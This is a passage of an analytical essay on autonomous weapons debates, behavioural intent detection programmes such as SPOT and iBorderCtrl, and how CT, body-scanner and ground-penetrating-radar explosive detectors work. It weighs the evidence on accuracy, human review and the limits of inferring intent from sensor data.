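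The argument gives less support to the claim that soldiers must be able to read the evidence. A patrol that recognises the farmer with his weekly load of fertiliser knows something the scanner does not measure, even though it cannot interpret radar. But if the oddity is in the radar signal, soldiers who cannot read radar will miss it however long they look. The argument therefore favours giving soldiers their own information and the authority to hold fire, backed by engineers who understand the signal.

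Soldiers who can overrule a false alarm can also overrule a true one. If they may use their judgement only to hold fire, and never to strike without an alarm, their mistakes let bombs through but do not destroy any additional harmless cars. Experiments are needed to measure how often people overrule correct alarms.

### People as matches to a profile

The dignity argument applies whatever the machine's error rate. Article 36 quotes the complaint that people "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this view, even when the machine picks a lawful target, nobody has considered him as a human being or asked whether there was an alternative to attacking him. Attackers are always free to spare someone they could lawfully kill, but if they set a profile in advance, they make that decision before anyone knows who he is.

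This argument holds however accurate the machines become, but it also condemns much besides machines. A gunner who shells a barracks at night does not consider the men inside individually, though campaigners could reply that he has at least made a judgement about the barracks. At the other extreme, a body scanner compares every airline passenger with a profile, and few travellers consider this as great an attack on human dignity as a drone strike, presumably because the worst that normally follows is a pat-down. The objection seems strongest when the harm is grave and no person properly examines the case beforehand.

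As a remedy, the ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests wording that would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, as well as any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ban is modeled on the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC's case for it rests largely on the risk of mistakes. Heller thinks machines could learn the few gestures that signal surrender, but the ICRC points out in its position paper that states disagree even about the white flag. France and Belgium take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate.

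A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people might not cover a weapon that detects and strikes car bombs. Because it looks for explosives, its target profile describes an object, even though the strike would kill the driver. Brehm's note repeats an ICRC warning that weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside them. The ICRC would close much of this gap with a second rule that restricts autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under that rule, they could not target an ordinary car, even if it carried a bomb.

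Brehm raises two other risks that high average accuracy can hide. Profiles may work against particular groups, above all civilian men of military age, so a detector could be very accurate overall and still make most of its errors about them. Armies may also make a weapon safer by clearing an area and treating anyone still there as suspect. People would then have to show that they are harmless, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. Certifying a detector for a particular road could have this effect if soldiers assumed that innocent drivers knew to stay away.

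### A reply to Heller

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published Heller's defence of autonomous weapons and later ran a symposium on it. In one reply, Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that comparing people with machines is the wrong test, because armies mostly intend to use the two together and the mistakes of each affect the other. People choose the categories, label the training data and decide what counts as suspicious, and the software then shapes what commanders believe. If a system treats frequent changes of phone number as one sign of a fighter, it relies on somebody's assumption, which remains in the system even if tired soldiers no longer make the final decision.

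Bo also challenges the accuracy claims. A weapon has to recognise people it must not attack as well as people it may, and many states accept that it is still difficult to train systems to recognise the wounded, or civilians who have stopped fighting. There is no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. There are also no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so Heller has no reliable human error rate to compare with the machine's. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that people judge targets better than machines, because that claim needs the same statistics.

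Bo's more basic objection is that obeying the rule of distinction requires a judgement about the situation as well as the correct classification of objects. Bo cites the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who argues that an algorithm's output is not such a judgement. Heller partly answers this by leaving the legal judgement to the people who certify a weapon for a mission. His main disagreement with Bo is over whether anyone can make that judgement for a whole type of situation before the particular car appears.

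Like Heller, Bo doubts that having a person at the screen is enough, because the software may already have done the analysis. If so, a rule that a human must approve each strike could be met without anyone judging the evidence.

### Human judgement in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said these include control and human judgement, and that people can understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

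Little of this concerns sensor evidence, as the draft that the experts debated shows. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomed four components of human control in the draft: a responsible chain of command, limits on matters such as targets, time and area, a rule that only a human may change the mission, and a way to switch the weapon off. None of these requires anyone to look at the evidence before a strike. The draft did, however, again require such weapons to be explainable, as Human Rights Watch had asked in January.

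Negotiators also argued over word order, and "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both. Greece preferred the original but told the United Nations meeting that it could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been cut. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. States can therefore all endorse human judgement but mean quite different things by it.

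*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Peru's ambassador proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the November conference in Geneva, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots criticised it as a diluted mandate.

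Even a strong treaty might not cover most alarms. The talks concern weapons that choose their own targets, and the ICRC's position paper expressly leaves decision support systems aside. A detector that alerts an officer, who then orders a strike, would normally not be covered. A July 2024 draft extended the definition to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36 (2024) welcomed this as a way to close loopholes. Under such wording, coverage would depend largely on whether an officer gives more than nominal input when he approves an alarm he cannot assess.

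## The view that sensors can find objects but not intentions

Some critics doubt that sensor evidence can show what somebody plans to do. People who argue about testing and human judgement mostly assume that the evidence contains an answer, which a machine or a person might read correctly. An X-ray machine can measure the density of an explosive, but sensors can detect a plan to blow up an aircraft only through its effects on the planner's body, and a fear of flying can have the same effects.

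If these critics are right, no amount of testing will make an intent detector work, and its alarms give a human reviewer no information about intent. They can draw on a lot of evidence, because the United States spent years paying airport staff to look for signs of bad intentions. *Bad Trip* (2017), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union, puts the cost at $1.5 billion or more.

### From a pulse to a plan

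Systems said to detect a plan to do harm usually start with a sensor that measures something about the body, such as pulse, sweat, gaze, gait or facial expression. The designers treat the measurement as a sign of a state such as fear, and that state as a sign of a plan.

Sensors measure pulse and skin temperature fairly well, though poor light or a turned head can spoil a reading. It is less clear what a reading means, because a racing heart may come from fear, coffee, illness or a run to the gate. Tom Ormerod, a psychologist who studies how investigators detect lies, told *Nature* in 2011 that merely giving a fingerprint at immigration raises most honest travellers' heart rates.

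Faces are no easier to interpret. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues with differing views of emotion reviewed the research. They asked whether people usually make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. Angry adults scowled only about 30% of the time. That is more often than chance, so a scowl carries some information. But people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, so software that labels every scowl as anger will make many mistakes. The review also covers research in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear.

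Even a correct reading of fear doesn't show what the person is afraid of. Passengers worry about flying, undeclared brandy, or the officer staring at them. An attacker may be terrified, or may have made up his mind and feel calm.

A hypothetical example shows how the errors build up. Suppose that 80% of attackers and 20% of ordinary passengers are afraid at the checkpoint. A perfect fear detector would flag 80% of the attackers and 20% of the ordinary passengers, so an attacker would be four times as likely to be flagged. If the detector instead flags 70% of frightened people and 30% of calm ones, it will flag 62% of the attackers and 38% of the ordinary passengers. An attacker is then only about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged.

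In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific support for reading mental states from the body was "strongest for elementary states" such as simple emotions, weak for deception, and nonexistent for highly complex states. Its example of a highly complex state was terrorist intent and beliefs. DHS (2013), a letter defending the department's own screening programme, quotes the finding but omits that example.

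### Learning without attackers

Software can sometimes predict what people are about to do. Driverless cars, for example, predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A pedestrian's intention is as private as an attacker's, but developers can train the software on film of thousands of pedestrians that shows whether each one stepped out a few seconds later, and they can collect as many examples as they like.

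Nobody can do this with people who attack aircraft. In 2010 Lord, who led the GAO's early reviews of the US programme, identified 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots who had travelled, between them, at least 23 times through airports where the programme operated. He suggested that TSA study any checkpoint video of them for unusual behaviour, but 23 journeys are far too few to train software on. At least two of these travellers were on their way to join or train with a group abroad, so what they felt in the queue may not resemble what a bomber feels.

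Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as actors, volunteers who lie on request, and real passengers who turn out to have drugs or false papers. DHS researchers acknowledged in 2008 that nobody knew whether people planning a hostile act show the same signs as people lying about something they have already done. That same year, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, complained that earlier studies had wrongly treated success in finding drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in finding terrorists (reported by Lord in 2013).

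### A detector made of people

The US programme, SPOT, worked much like a detector with a threshold, except that it used officers instead of sensors. TSA trained them to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, each worth a number of points. A passenger whose total passed the threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and some casual conversation. If the total kept rising, or the officers found something such as a false passport, they called the police. TSA said officers needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger, and that the extra screening took about 13 minutes.

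TSA began deploying SPOT across the country in late 2006 without first finding out whether it worked. It had tried the programme at a few New England airports, but only to see whether staff could run it. TSA cited the psychologist Paul Ekman's research on emotion to support its signs, but Ekman told the GAO that it was unclear whether the signs and points could work at an airport, because nobody had done credible research on the question.

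The GAO's reviews of 2010 and 2013 give the results for two periods. About 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports during the first.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, at 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals for extra screening | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Referrals to police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrests | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of extra screenings | 0.7% | 0.6% |

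The most common reason for arrest in the first period was being in the country illegally (427 people), followed by outstanding warrants (209) and false documents (166). TSA did not identify a link to terrorism in any of these cases. The arrests are poor evidence that SPOT worked, because if police question 14,000 people anywhere, some will have warrants. The lack of terrorism links doesn't prove that SPOT failed, since even a perfect detector would have caught no attackers if none had come.

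### "Only a closer look"

DHS replied that SPOT looked for unusually strong signs of simple emotions, such as fear and stress, and sent the people who showed them to more thorough screening. It did not try to identify terrorists, or even liars. On this account, SPOT only had to infer emotion from behaviour, which is better supported than inferring intent from emotion, and a mistake delayed the passenger by a few minutes.

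Lord answered that TSA's own strategic plan gave the purpose as finding people who intend to do harm. A bigger weakness in the argument he was answering is that an airport can also choose people for a closer look by lottery, which takes little training and cannot single out an ethnic group. Watching for signs of fear is worthwhile only if it finds more attackers than a lottery would. The closer look is also mostly a search for objects. A pat-down can find a bomb, but if a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous, officers can only question the passenger, who may decline to talk.

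DHS commissioned a comparison of SPOT with random selection. At 43 airports over 11 months, officers gave extra screening to 23,265 passengers they had picked by SPOT's rules and 71,589 they had picked at random. The researchers counted a passenger as "high-risk" if officers found false documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if police made an arrest. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find such a passenger, depending on the outcome measured. Willis (2011), who managed the research for DHS, gave Congress a figure of nine times in *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*.

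Lord found that the comparison behind these figures was unfair. The officers knew which passengers they had picked for their behaviour and may have searched them harder. Those passengers also started with enough points to pass the first threshold, while randomly chosen passengers started at or near zero, yet both groups needed the same total before officers called the police. Because only passengers who met the police could be arrested, the scoring system helped to produce more arrests among SPOT's picks.

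The random selection was also flawed. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Staff at several airports excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. If those passengers were low-risk, excluding them made the random group look riskier and SPOT look less effective. The study therefore had errors in both directions, and Lord concluded that it could not establish whether SPOT was effective. Even with a perfect design, the study would have measured how well officers found false papers and contraband, not how well they detected plans to attack.

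DHS said that the flaws were too small to matter and that an advisory committee had endorsed the main result. The committee's twelve members met for one day, and TSA did not let them see the data or the list of signs.

### What the signs were worth

The same study looked at about 248,000 earlier referrals and reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. Lord repeated the analysis using all the data and found 18 such signs, along with 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. DHS called this analysis misleading. Lord himself considered the underlying records too unreliable to support firm conclusions, and they give no reason to be confident in the list of signs.

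Officers did not apply the list consistently either. Their average referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers analysed had no connection with any referral in two years. In interviews, 21 of 25 officers said that colleagues could interpret some behaviours differently. The airport where an officer worked had the biggest influence on their referral rate. Differences between airports' passengers may explain part of this, but a passenger's chance of extra screening also seems to have depended on who was on duty.

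When signs are this vague, officers may fall back on appearance. Lord describes a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers selected for their behaviour were sent on for questioning more often than passengers selected at random, but no more often than people who resembled them physically. In the United States, 5 of the 25 officers said profiling was going on at their airports, while the other 20 had not seen any. These samples were small, but researchers could not analyse all SPOT referrals because the database did not record passengers' race.

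Most of the wider research is also discouraging. Reviews covering more than 400 studies over 60 years found that people who judge from behaviour whether someone is lying are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 2006 review found that people with relevant training, such as police officers, did no better than others.

DHS objected that most of these experiments used low-stakes lies told in laboratories. In *Testimony*, Ekman (2011) also distinguished his work on high-stakes lies from experiments by the psychologist Maria Hartwig, which he considered of little relevance to SPOT. Hartwig disagreed, and TSA's *Answers to Questions from House Hearing on Behavioral Science and Security* describes the dispute. DHS's objection is reasonable, because a student lying for course credit is a poor model of a suicide bomber, but it still leaves SPOT without good evidence. Lord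 also pointed out that the reviews did include some high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. DHS said that it had supportive research of its own but could not publish it for security reasons.

TSA later cut the programme's funding and shortened the list to 36 signs. In 2017 the GAO checked all 178 sources TSA cited for the new list. It found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites, and another 21 contained no original research. Of the 20 original studies, 5 fell short of research standards and 12 were not relevant to the signs they were cited for. The remaining 3 supported 8 of the signs, and the other 28 had no valid evidence. Another GAO review that year found TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection.

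### Sensors instead of officers

All this might show only that people are bad at reading behaviour. Machines don't get tired, and they can measure things that officers can't see. Lord himself described early research on automated systems as more promising than SPOT. One example was analysing video frame by frame for expressions that last a fraction of a second, which an officer at a checkpoint could never do in time.

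DHS had been working on such a machine for years. Project Hostile Intent, which included the software for analysing silent video of interviews, became Future Attribute Screening Technology, or FAST. FAST was a mobile laboratory whose sensors measured heartbeat and breathing from a distance, tracked eye movements, recorded the voice and measured facial temperature. In September 2008 a DHS spokesman said FAST was 78% accurate at detecting "mal-intent" and 80% accurate at detecting deception.

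The people with mal-intent were volunteers whom the organisers had told to act as if they meant harm. Accuracy was therefore measured against that instruction rather than real intent, and FAST may have detected the effort of acting or the excitement of taking part in a test. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many volunteers received the instruction. If one in five did, a machine that never raised an alarm would have been 80% accurate. The test was not a controlled, double-blind study. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists thought the premise was mistaken because nobody had shown that malicious intent has its own physical signature.

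The Israeli company WeCU tried to avoid relying on signs of fear. Its system showed travellers an image linked to a particular threat, such as the emblem of a terrorist group, and measured whether their bodies reacted. In theory, a member of the group would react even if he was calm, and a nervous tourist would not. But the system detects familiarity, so a journalist who covers the group might also react, as might someone whose brother it killed. WeCU said in 2010 that 95% of the people it flagged in tests were "persons of interest" whom the authorities would want to question, which is a much looser standard than planning an attack. Its chief executive accepted that the system could not determine why someone had reacted.

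The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions on webcam while software searched their faces for small movements it had learned to associate with lying. Human guards received a risk score and made the decision. The developers had trained and tested the lie detector on 32 volunteers who were only pretending to be truthful or lying travellers, and reported that it was right about three times in four. A result of 24 correct out of 32 is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 57% to 89%.

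In 2019 a reporter for *The Intercept* tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered truthfully. It classified 4 of her 16 answers as lies, which is consistent with an error rate of one in four.

Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, asked to see the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU's research agency withheld many of them to protect the developers' commercial interests, and he sued. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, on material about such technology in general, but let the agency withhold material about iBorderCtrl's own tools. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023. A traveller contesting such a score may therefore be unable to examine either the signal or the tests.

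Companies still sell similar products. Vibraimage, a Russian system, is marketed as a way to infer people's emotions and intentions from tiny head movements on video. In *Suspect AI* (2021), James Wright found little reliable evidence that it works, although security staff had used it at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Around the 2024 Paris Olympics, France tested camera software for a more modest task, detecting eight kinds of visible event, such as abandoned bags and people entering a closed area. An official evaluation in early 2025 found that the results varied greatly with the type of event and the setting. But an operator who received an alarm could check the picture to see whether, for example, there was a bag.

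### Stories and acts

The best result for finding deceptive passengers comes from a method that relies on questioning and ignores the body. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015), Ormerod and Coral Dando ran a randomised trial at international airports with mock passengers who had false cover stories. The security agents did not know which passengers were part of the trial. Agents who looked for suspicious signs caught fewer than 5% of the mock passengers. Other agents chatted with passengers and asked unexpected questions that a truthful person could easily answer, such as questions about the place where they said they worked, and these agents caught 66%.

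The mock passengers lied about themselves but planned no attack, so this trial did not test whether an intention to attack can be detected either. But a second officer can check evidence such as an inconsistent story, and the passenger can explain it. A machine might well help, for instance by suggesting questions or comparing answers with travel records.

People reveal their intentions by what they do, so the strict claim that sensors can never find intentions is too strong. Video of a man burying a wired shell beside a road is good evidence of what he intends, and the military definition of hostile intent depends on such observable facts. The critics have a stronger case when the evidence is a pulse or a facial expression.

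A hidden bomb falls between these cases. Few people have an innocent reason to transport one, so a correct detection reveals a good deal about somebody's intentions, though not necessarily the driver's. The driver may not know the bomb is in the boot or may be acting under threat. The detection also does not show whether the bomb is meant for the next checkpoint or for a warehouse across the border.

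### Where the three views part

If a scanner reported a bomb in an approaching car and nobody could interpret its data, people who hold the three views would disagree about several things.

Sceptics about intentions would accept that the signal might reveal explosive material, but would deny that it could reveal what the driver means to do. Heller would answer that the driver's state of mind is seldom legally relevant. Whether radar or any other sensor can pick out the explosive is a question of physics that none of the three views settles.

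How often such an alarm is right depends partly on how rare bombs are on that road. Anyone who relies on the scanner's test results has to show that they apply there, and a critic has to say how well the soldiers would do without the scanner.

They also disagree about human review. Those who want a person to judge the evidence see it as the main safeguard. Heller doubts that it helps, and a sceptic about intentions would add that a reviewer cannot find a plan that is not in the data.

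They also differ on whether testing can replace understanding. London and Durán think it often can, while the ICRC wants users to know how a weapon works. The history of SPOT and FAST is a reason for testers to understand at least what they are measuring, since good scores at detecting smugglers and actors were little evidence that the programs could detect attackers.

If soldiers destroy the car and find only cement, somebody has to be held responsible. Heller would hold the people who certified the scanner for that road responsible, and Brehm objects to blaming an officer for a decision he could not properly understand. A sceptic about intentions would also ask who decided that a signal from the boot proved what the driver meant to do.

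## What sensor signals can show about a concealed explosive

Most US airports scan checked bags for bombs with computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays. CT measures how strongly objects absorb X-rays, but it "does not have the ability to detect explosives", according to the National Academies. Software uses the measurements to estimate the physical properties of each object in the bag, and raises an alarm if they match those of a known explosive.

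Other detectors also work indirectly. Body scanners detect objects under clothing, and radar detects echoes from objects buried under a road. People have stopped judging the data from these sensors, though not always because they couldn't interpret it by eye.

### Measuring a material with X-rays

An ordinary X-ray image records how much of the beam gets through the bag. If a book lets half of the X-rays through and a shoe behind it lets half of the rest through, a quarter of them reach the detector. *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that interprets such images, gives the general rule, known as the Beer–Lambert law. A beam that enters a material with strength I₀ leaves with strength I₀e^(−μx), where x is the material's thickness and μ measures how strongly it weakens X-rays. When the beam crosses several materials, their values of μx add up.

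A single X-ray image shows only the total absorption along each line through a bag, so a thick piece of a weak absorber can look the same as a thin piece of a strong one. CT distinguishes them by viewing the bag from many directions. Suppose a bag consists of four cells in a square, and the absorption totals are 5 for the top row, 5 for the bottom row, 4 for the left column and 3 for the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The top row, left column and diagonal all cross the top-left cell, and their totals add up to 12. That sum counts the top-left cell three times and each of the others once. The two rows show that all four cells add up to 10, so the remaining 2 is twice the value of the top-left cell, which is therefore 1. The other values are then 4 for the top right, 3 for the bottom left and 2 for the bottom right.

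A real scanner solves the same kind of problem for a vast number of cells, called voxels. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies And Third Party Involvement with Advancements* (Martz and Crawford, 2011) describes how an X-ray tube and a bank of detectors circle the bag about twice a second while a computer combines the views to estimate μ for each voxel. This value is closely related to the density of the material there.

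Some scanners measure the bag at two X-ray energies, which lets the computer calculate both the density and the "effective atomic number" of each voxel. An element's atomic number is the number of protons in its nucleus, and the effective atomic number is a sort of average, because most materials contain several elements. Atoms weaken the beam mainly by absorbing X-rays, which depends heavily on atomic number, or by deflecting them, which depends mostly on density. The balance between these effects shifts with the X-ray energy, so the two readings give the computer two equations to solve for the two properties.

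### From voxels to an alarm

The software next has to group the voxels into objects, a step called segmentation. This is hard in a tightly packed suitcase, where a bottle may touch a shoe. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (Wang, Ismail and Breckon, 2019) describes one solution. The program removes the outer voxels from everything, which breaks the thin bridges between touching objects. It then labels the separated pieces, restores the removed voxels, and splits any piece that seems to contain more than one material.

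Each object now has an average density and, on some scanners, an effective atomic number. Known explosives occupy a certain region on a graph of these two properties, and the software raises an alarm when an object falls inside that region. Manufacturers may also use other features, which Martz and Crawford say are proprietary.

Density and effective atomic number are not enough to identify a chemical. Explosives and many everyday goods consist largely of the same light elements, such as carbon and oxygen, so their effective atomic numbers are similar, and some have similar densities too. A harmless object that matches an explosive in both properties will set off the alarm even if the scanner measures it perfectly. Measurement errors cause more false alarms, because designers have to widen the range of values that triggers the alarm to allow for them, and more harmless goods then fall within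 it. The software may also merge two adjacent harmless items into one object whose average properties match those of an explosive.

A screener looking at the flagged object sees its shape and position, and perhaps a colour that indicates a broad class of material. They may recognise the packaging, but that does not prove what is inside. Showing the density next to the picture would not help much, since the screener could only compare it with the list the software has already used.

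An engineer can still explain that the alarm went off because the object's density and atomic number fell within a certain region. This explanation comes close to the intelligible account of a classification that Maya Brehm asks for, although no one could confirm it by looking at the image.

Other instruments measure something closer to chemical identity. The National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013), a study of false alarms in baggage CT, considers X-ray diffraction and mass spectrometry. X-ray diffraction reveals how the atoms in a material are spaced. Mass spectrometry identifies molecules by their mass, for example those picked up by a cloth wiped over a bag. Either could help settle a CT alarm because it measures a property that CT does not. However, Martz and Crawford reported in 2011 that the diffraction scanners certified for US airports handled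 too few bags an hour for airports to use them.

The National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004) warns that a positive signal from a perfect sensor would not prove that an explosive was present. A trace of explosive on a suitcase, for instance, might come from the hands of a quarry worker who handles explosives. The report also warns that systems relying on one source of information are likely to raise too many false alarms.

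### Shapes that a person can recognise

Guns and knives have characteristic shapes, but Wang and colleagues point out that explosive material can take many shapes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps the US government evaluate scanners, says that security staff can identify guns and knives with X-ray machines and metal detectors, and calls explosives the more complex problem.

Detection software is divided in the same way. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) explains that explosives detection systems recognise materials, while newer "automated prohibited item detection systems" also recognise shapes. The categories in Wen and colleagues' collection of X-ray images include handcuffs, hammers and scissors. One caption describes a backpack containing two metal-handled cleavers, which are recognisable by their shape. A screener can check an alarm for an object like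 this by looking at the marked area.

Good results at detecting shapes, such as the PatScan figure that Heller cites, are therefore weak evidence of how well software detects explosives. The two kinds of software can still work together on a bomb, with one looking for recognisable components and the other measuring the material.

### Why officers no longer see body scans

Millimetre-wave body scanners send out radio waves that pass through clothing and reflect off skin and objects against it. The scanners turn the reflections into an image of the body's surface. A trained officer could spot an object in that image, much as they could in a photograph, but would also see the passenger's body in some detail.

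Designers replaced the human viewer largely to protect privacy. *Demonstration of 3D ISAR Security Imaging at 24GHz* (2019), an engineering paper on a similar scanner, says that software that reports whether an anomaly is present can avoid an "invasion of public privacy". A 2012 US law required such software on airport body scanners. Officers now see a generic outline of a person with a box over the place to search. They cannot judge the evidence because it is deliberately withheld from them, whereas in baggage CT the image itself may not show enough.

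Biesecker, in *ATR Capability For Body Imagers Still High On False Alarms*, reported that early scanners with automatic recognition software at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport were producing 70 to 80% false or nuisance alarms, which a TSA official considered unacceptable for the United States. It is unclear whether that was a percentage of passengers or of alarms. A scanner that wrongly stopped three in four passengers would be almost useless, but one with three in four alarms false or trivial might be doing quite well, since hardly any passengers carry weapons.

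The 2019 engineering paper reports better results from the researchers' own laboratory, with an accuracy of about 96% and a miss rate of 0.3%. A person walked through the scanner with and without three concealed objects, and the researchers repeated each situation 20 times. If they made only 60 passes with an object, a single miss would give a rate of 1.7%, so they presumably calculated the miss rate from smaller units, such as individual images. Laboratory tests with so few objects cannot establish how the scanner would perform on a day's passengers.

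In 2017, DHS and TSA ran a public contest with $1.5 million in prizes to improve the software. The contest aimed to reduce false alarms while keeping security high, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge* (2017). The organisers supplied scans of volunteers. *Detecting Zones and Threat on 3D Body for Security in Airports* (Guimaraes and Tofighi, 2018) quotes DHS as saying that the volunteers varied in build and gender, wore anything from light summer clothes to heavy winter ones, and carried different numbers and types of threat. Entrants' software had to estimate how likely each of 17 body zones was to contain a threat.

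In *Prize Competitions for R&D*, Fortune and Lewis present, on behalf of DHS, the results of its screening algorithm contest, which drew 11,510 entrants, 508 first-round submissions and 149 second-round submissions. They say the programs exceeded the team's "optimistic expectations". Segmentation, or outlining the threat, was as hard as detecting it, and one illustration shows a program that found the threat but outlined it badly. MeriTalk's *DHS Names Screening Algorithm Contest Winners* reports that the winner combined several deep-learning models that examined the body from different angles. The runner-up merged flat images with three-dimensional data.

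Fortune and Lewis give no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so an outsider can't tell what expectations the programs beat. Accuracy per zone would also make the software look more reliable than it is for screening whole passengers. If a program wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless zones, and its mistakes in different zones were unrelated, about 16% of harmless passengers would set off at least one alarm.

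### Reading echoes from under a road

Ground-penetrating radar is closer to the military cases, because army vehicles can use it while driving to search a road for buried bombs. Malof, Reichman and colleagues (2018) tested software for such a system in *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection*. A row of antennas on the front of the vehicle sends pulses into the ground, and each antenna records the strength of the returning signal over time.

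One such recording is a wavy line. The first large bump is usually the surface of the road, and later ones may come from soil layers, stones, roots or a bomb, with no labels to tell them apart. Placing many recordings side by side on a computer gives more information. If an object lies 30 centimetres down, the pulse travels 60 centimetres there and back when the antenna is directly above it. When the antenna is 40 centimetres to one side, the object is 50 centimetres away and the pulse travels a metre. The echo therefore arrives later when the antenna is to either side, and the object appears as an arch in the combined image.

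A trained person can see an arch in the data, but stones and roots can also reflect the pulses, and the vehicle gathers data much faster than anyone could examine it. The software first removes the surface reflection from the data. A fast program called a prescreener then searches all the data for suspicious places, using the energy of the signal and the curve of the echo. A slower program called a discriminator examines a small block of data around each place and scores it.

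One of the programs that the researchers compared examines slices of the block, each showing all the echoes that arrive at the same moment. A buried threat looks round in these slices. The program divides each slice into nine cells and counts the directions in which the signal strength changes in each cell to describe the shape numerically. A classifier then compares this description with examples of threats and harmless ground. The program does this 350 times at slightly different positions and adds up the 25 highest results to get the score.

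The total ranks places by how suspicious they are. It is not a probability, so a place with twice the score of another is not necessarily twice as likely to contain a bomb. A soldier who asked why the vehicle had stopped could learn that the echo was shaped like those of buried threats in the training data, but would struggle to judge whether the comparison was a good one.

Four universities and the company that developed the prescreener took part in the evaluation, which the US Army funded. The vehicle made 90 runs over 13 test lanes at two American sites, covering about 120,000 square metres and passing over buried threats 4,552 times. The prescreener found about 96% of them. The researchers trained each discriminator on twelve lanes and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until every lane had served as the test, so no discriminator could succeed just by memorising the ground in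 its test lane.

The test was still easier than using the software in a new country would be. The 4,552 encounters involved 659 different buried objects, which the vehicle passed an average of about seven times each. The training data also included other lanes from the same site as each test lane. The evaluation therefore shows that the software can work on a new lane at a site it was trained on, but not whether it would work in unfamiliar soil or on devices built by other people.

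No single discriminator was best throughout, but combining all four improved detection at every false-alarm rate the researchers examined. The researchers converted the four scores to a common scale and multiplied them, so a place got a high combined score only if all four discriminators scored it highly. The discriminators used similar methods but evidently made somewhat different mistakes.

Malof and colleagues removed the false-alarm rate from their graphs because the radar system is proprietary. They measured it in false alarms per square metre, and whether anyone could use the system depends on it. At one false alarm per 1,000 square metres, for example, a vehicle scanning a strip three metres wide would stop for a false alarm about every 330 metres.

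### Deep learning and the shortage of threats

In older software, engineers chose what to measure, such as density or the curve of an echo. Deep learning instead uses many-layered networks that learn from labelled examples which features matter. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020), a survey of X-ray security research, links the adoption of deep learning to the success of convolutional neural networks, which are designed for images. Deep learning helps most with objects that are easy to recognise but hard to describe in rules, such as a pair of scissors seen from an odd angle.

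The drawback is that engineers may no longer be able to say which feature triggered an alarm. This matters less for scissors, because a screener can check for them by eye. But if a network replaced the comparison of density and atomic number, an explosives alarm would no longer have a simple explanation, and nobody could check it by eye.

Deep learning also needs many examples. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) describes a project with TSA that built a detector into a prototype scanner for live testing. Training it required X-ray images in which people had drawn a labeled box around each prohibited item. Ordinary luggage contains few such items. SIXray, a public collection from 2019, has over a million images, but only 8,929 contain a prohibited item, and it covers just six kinds.

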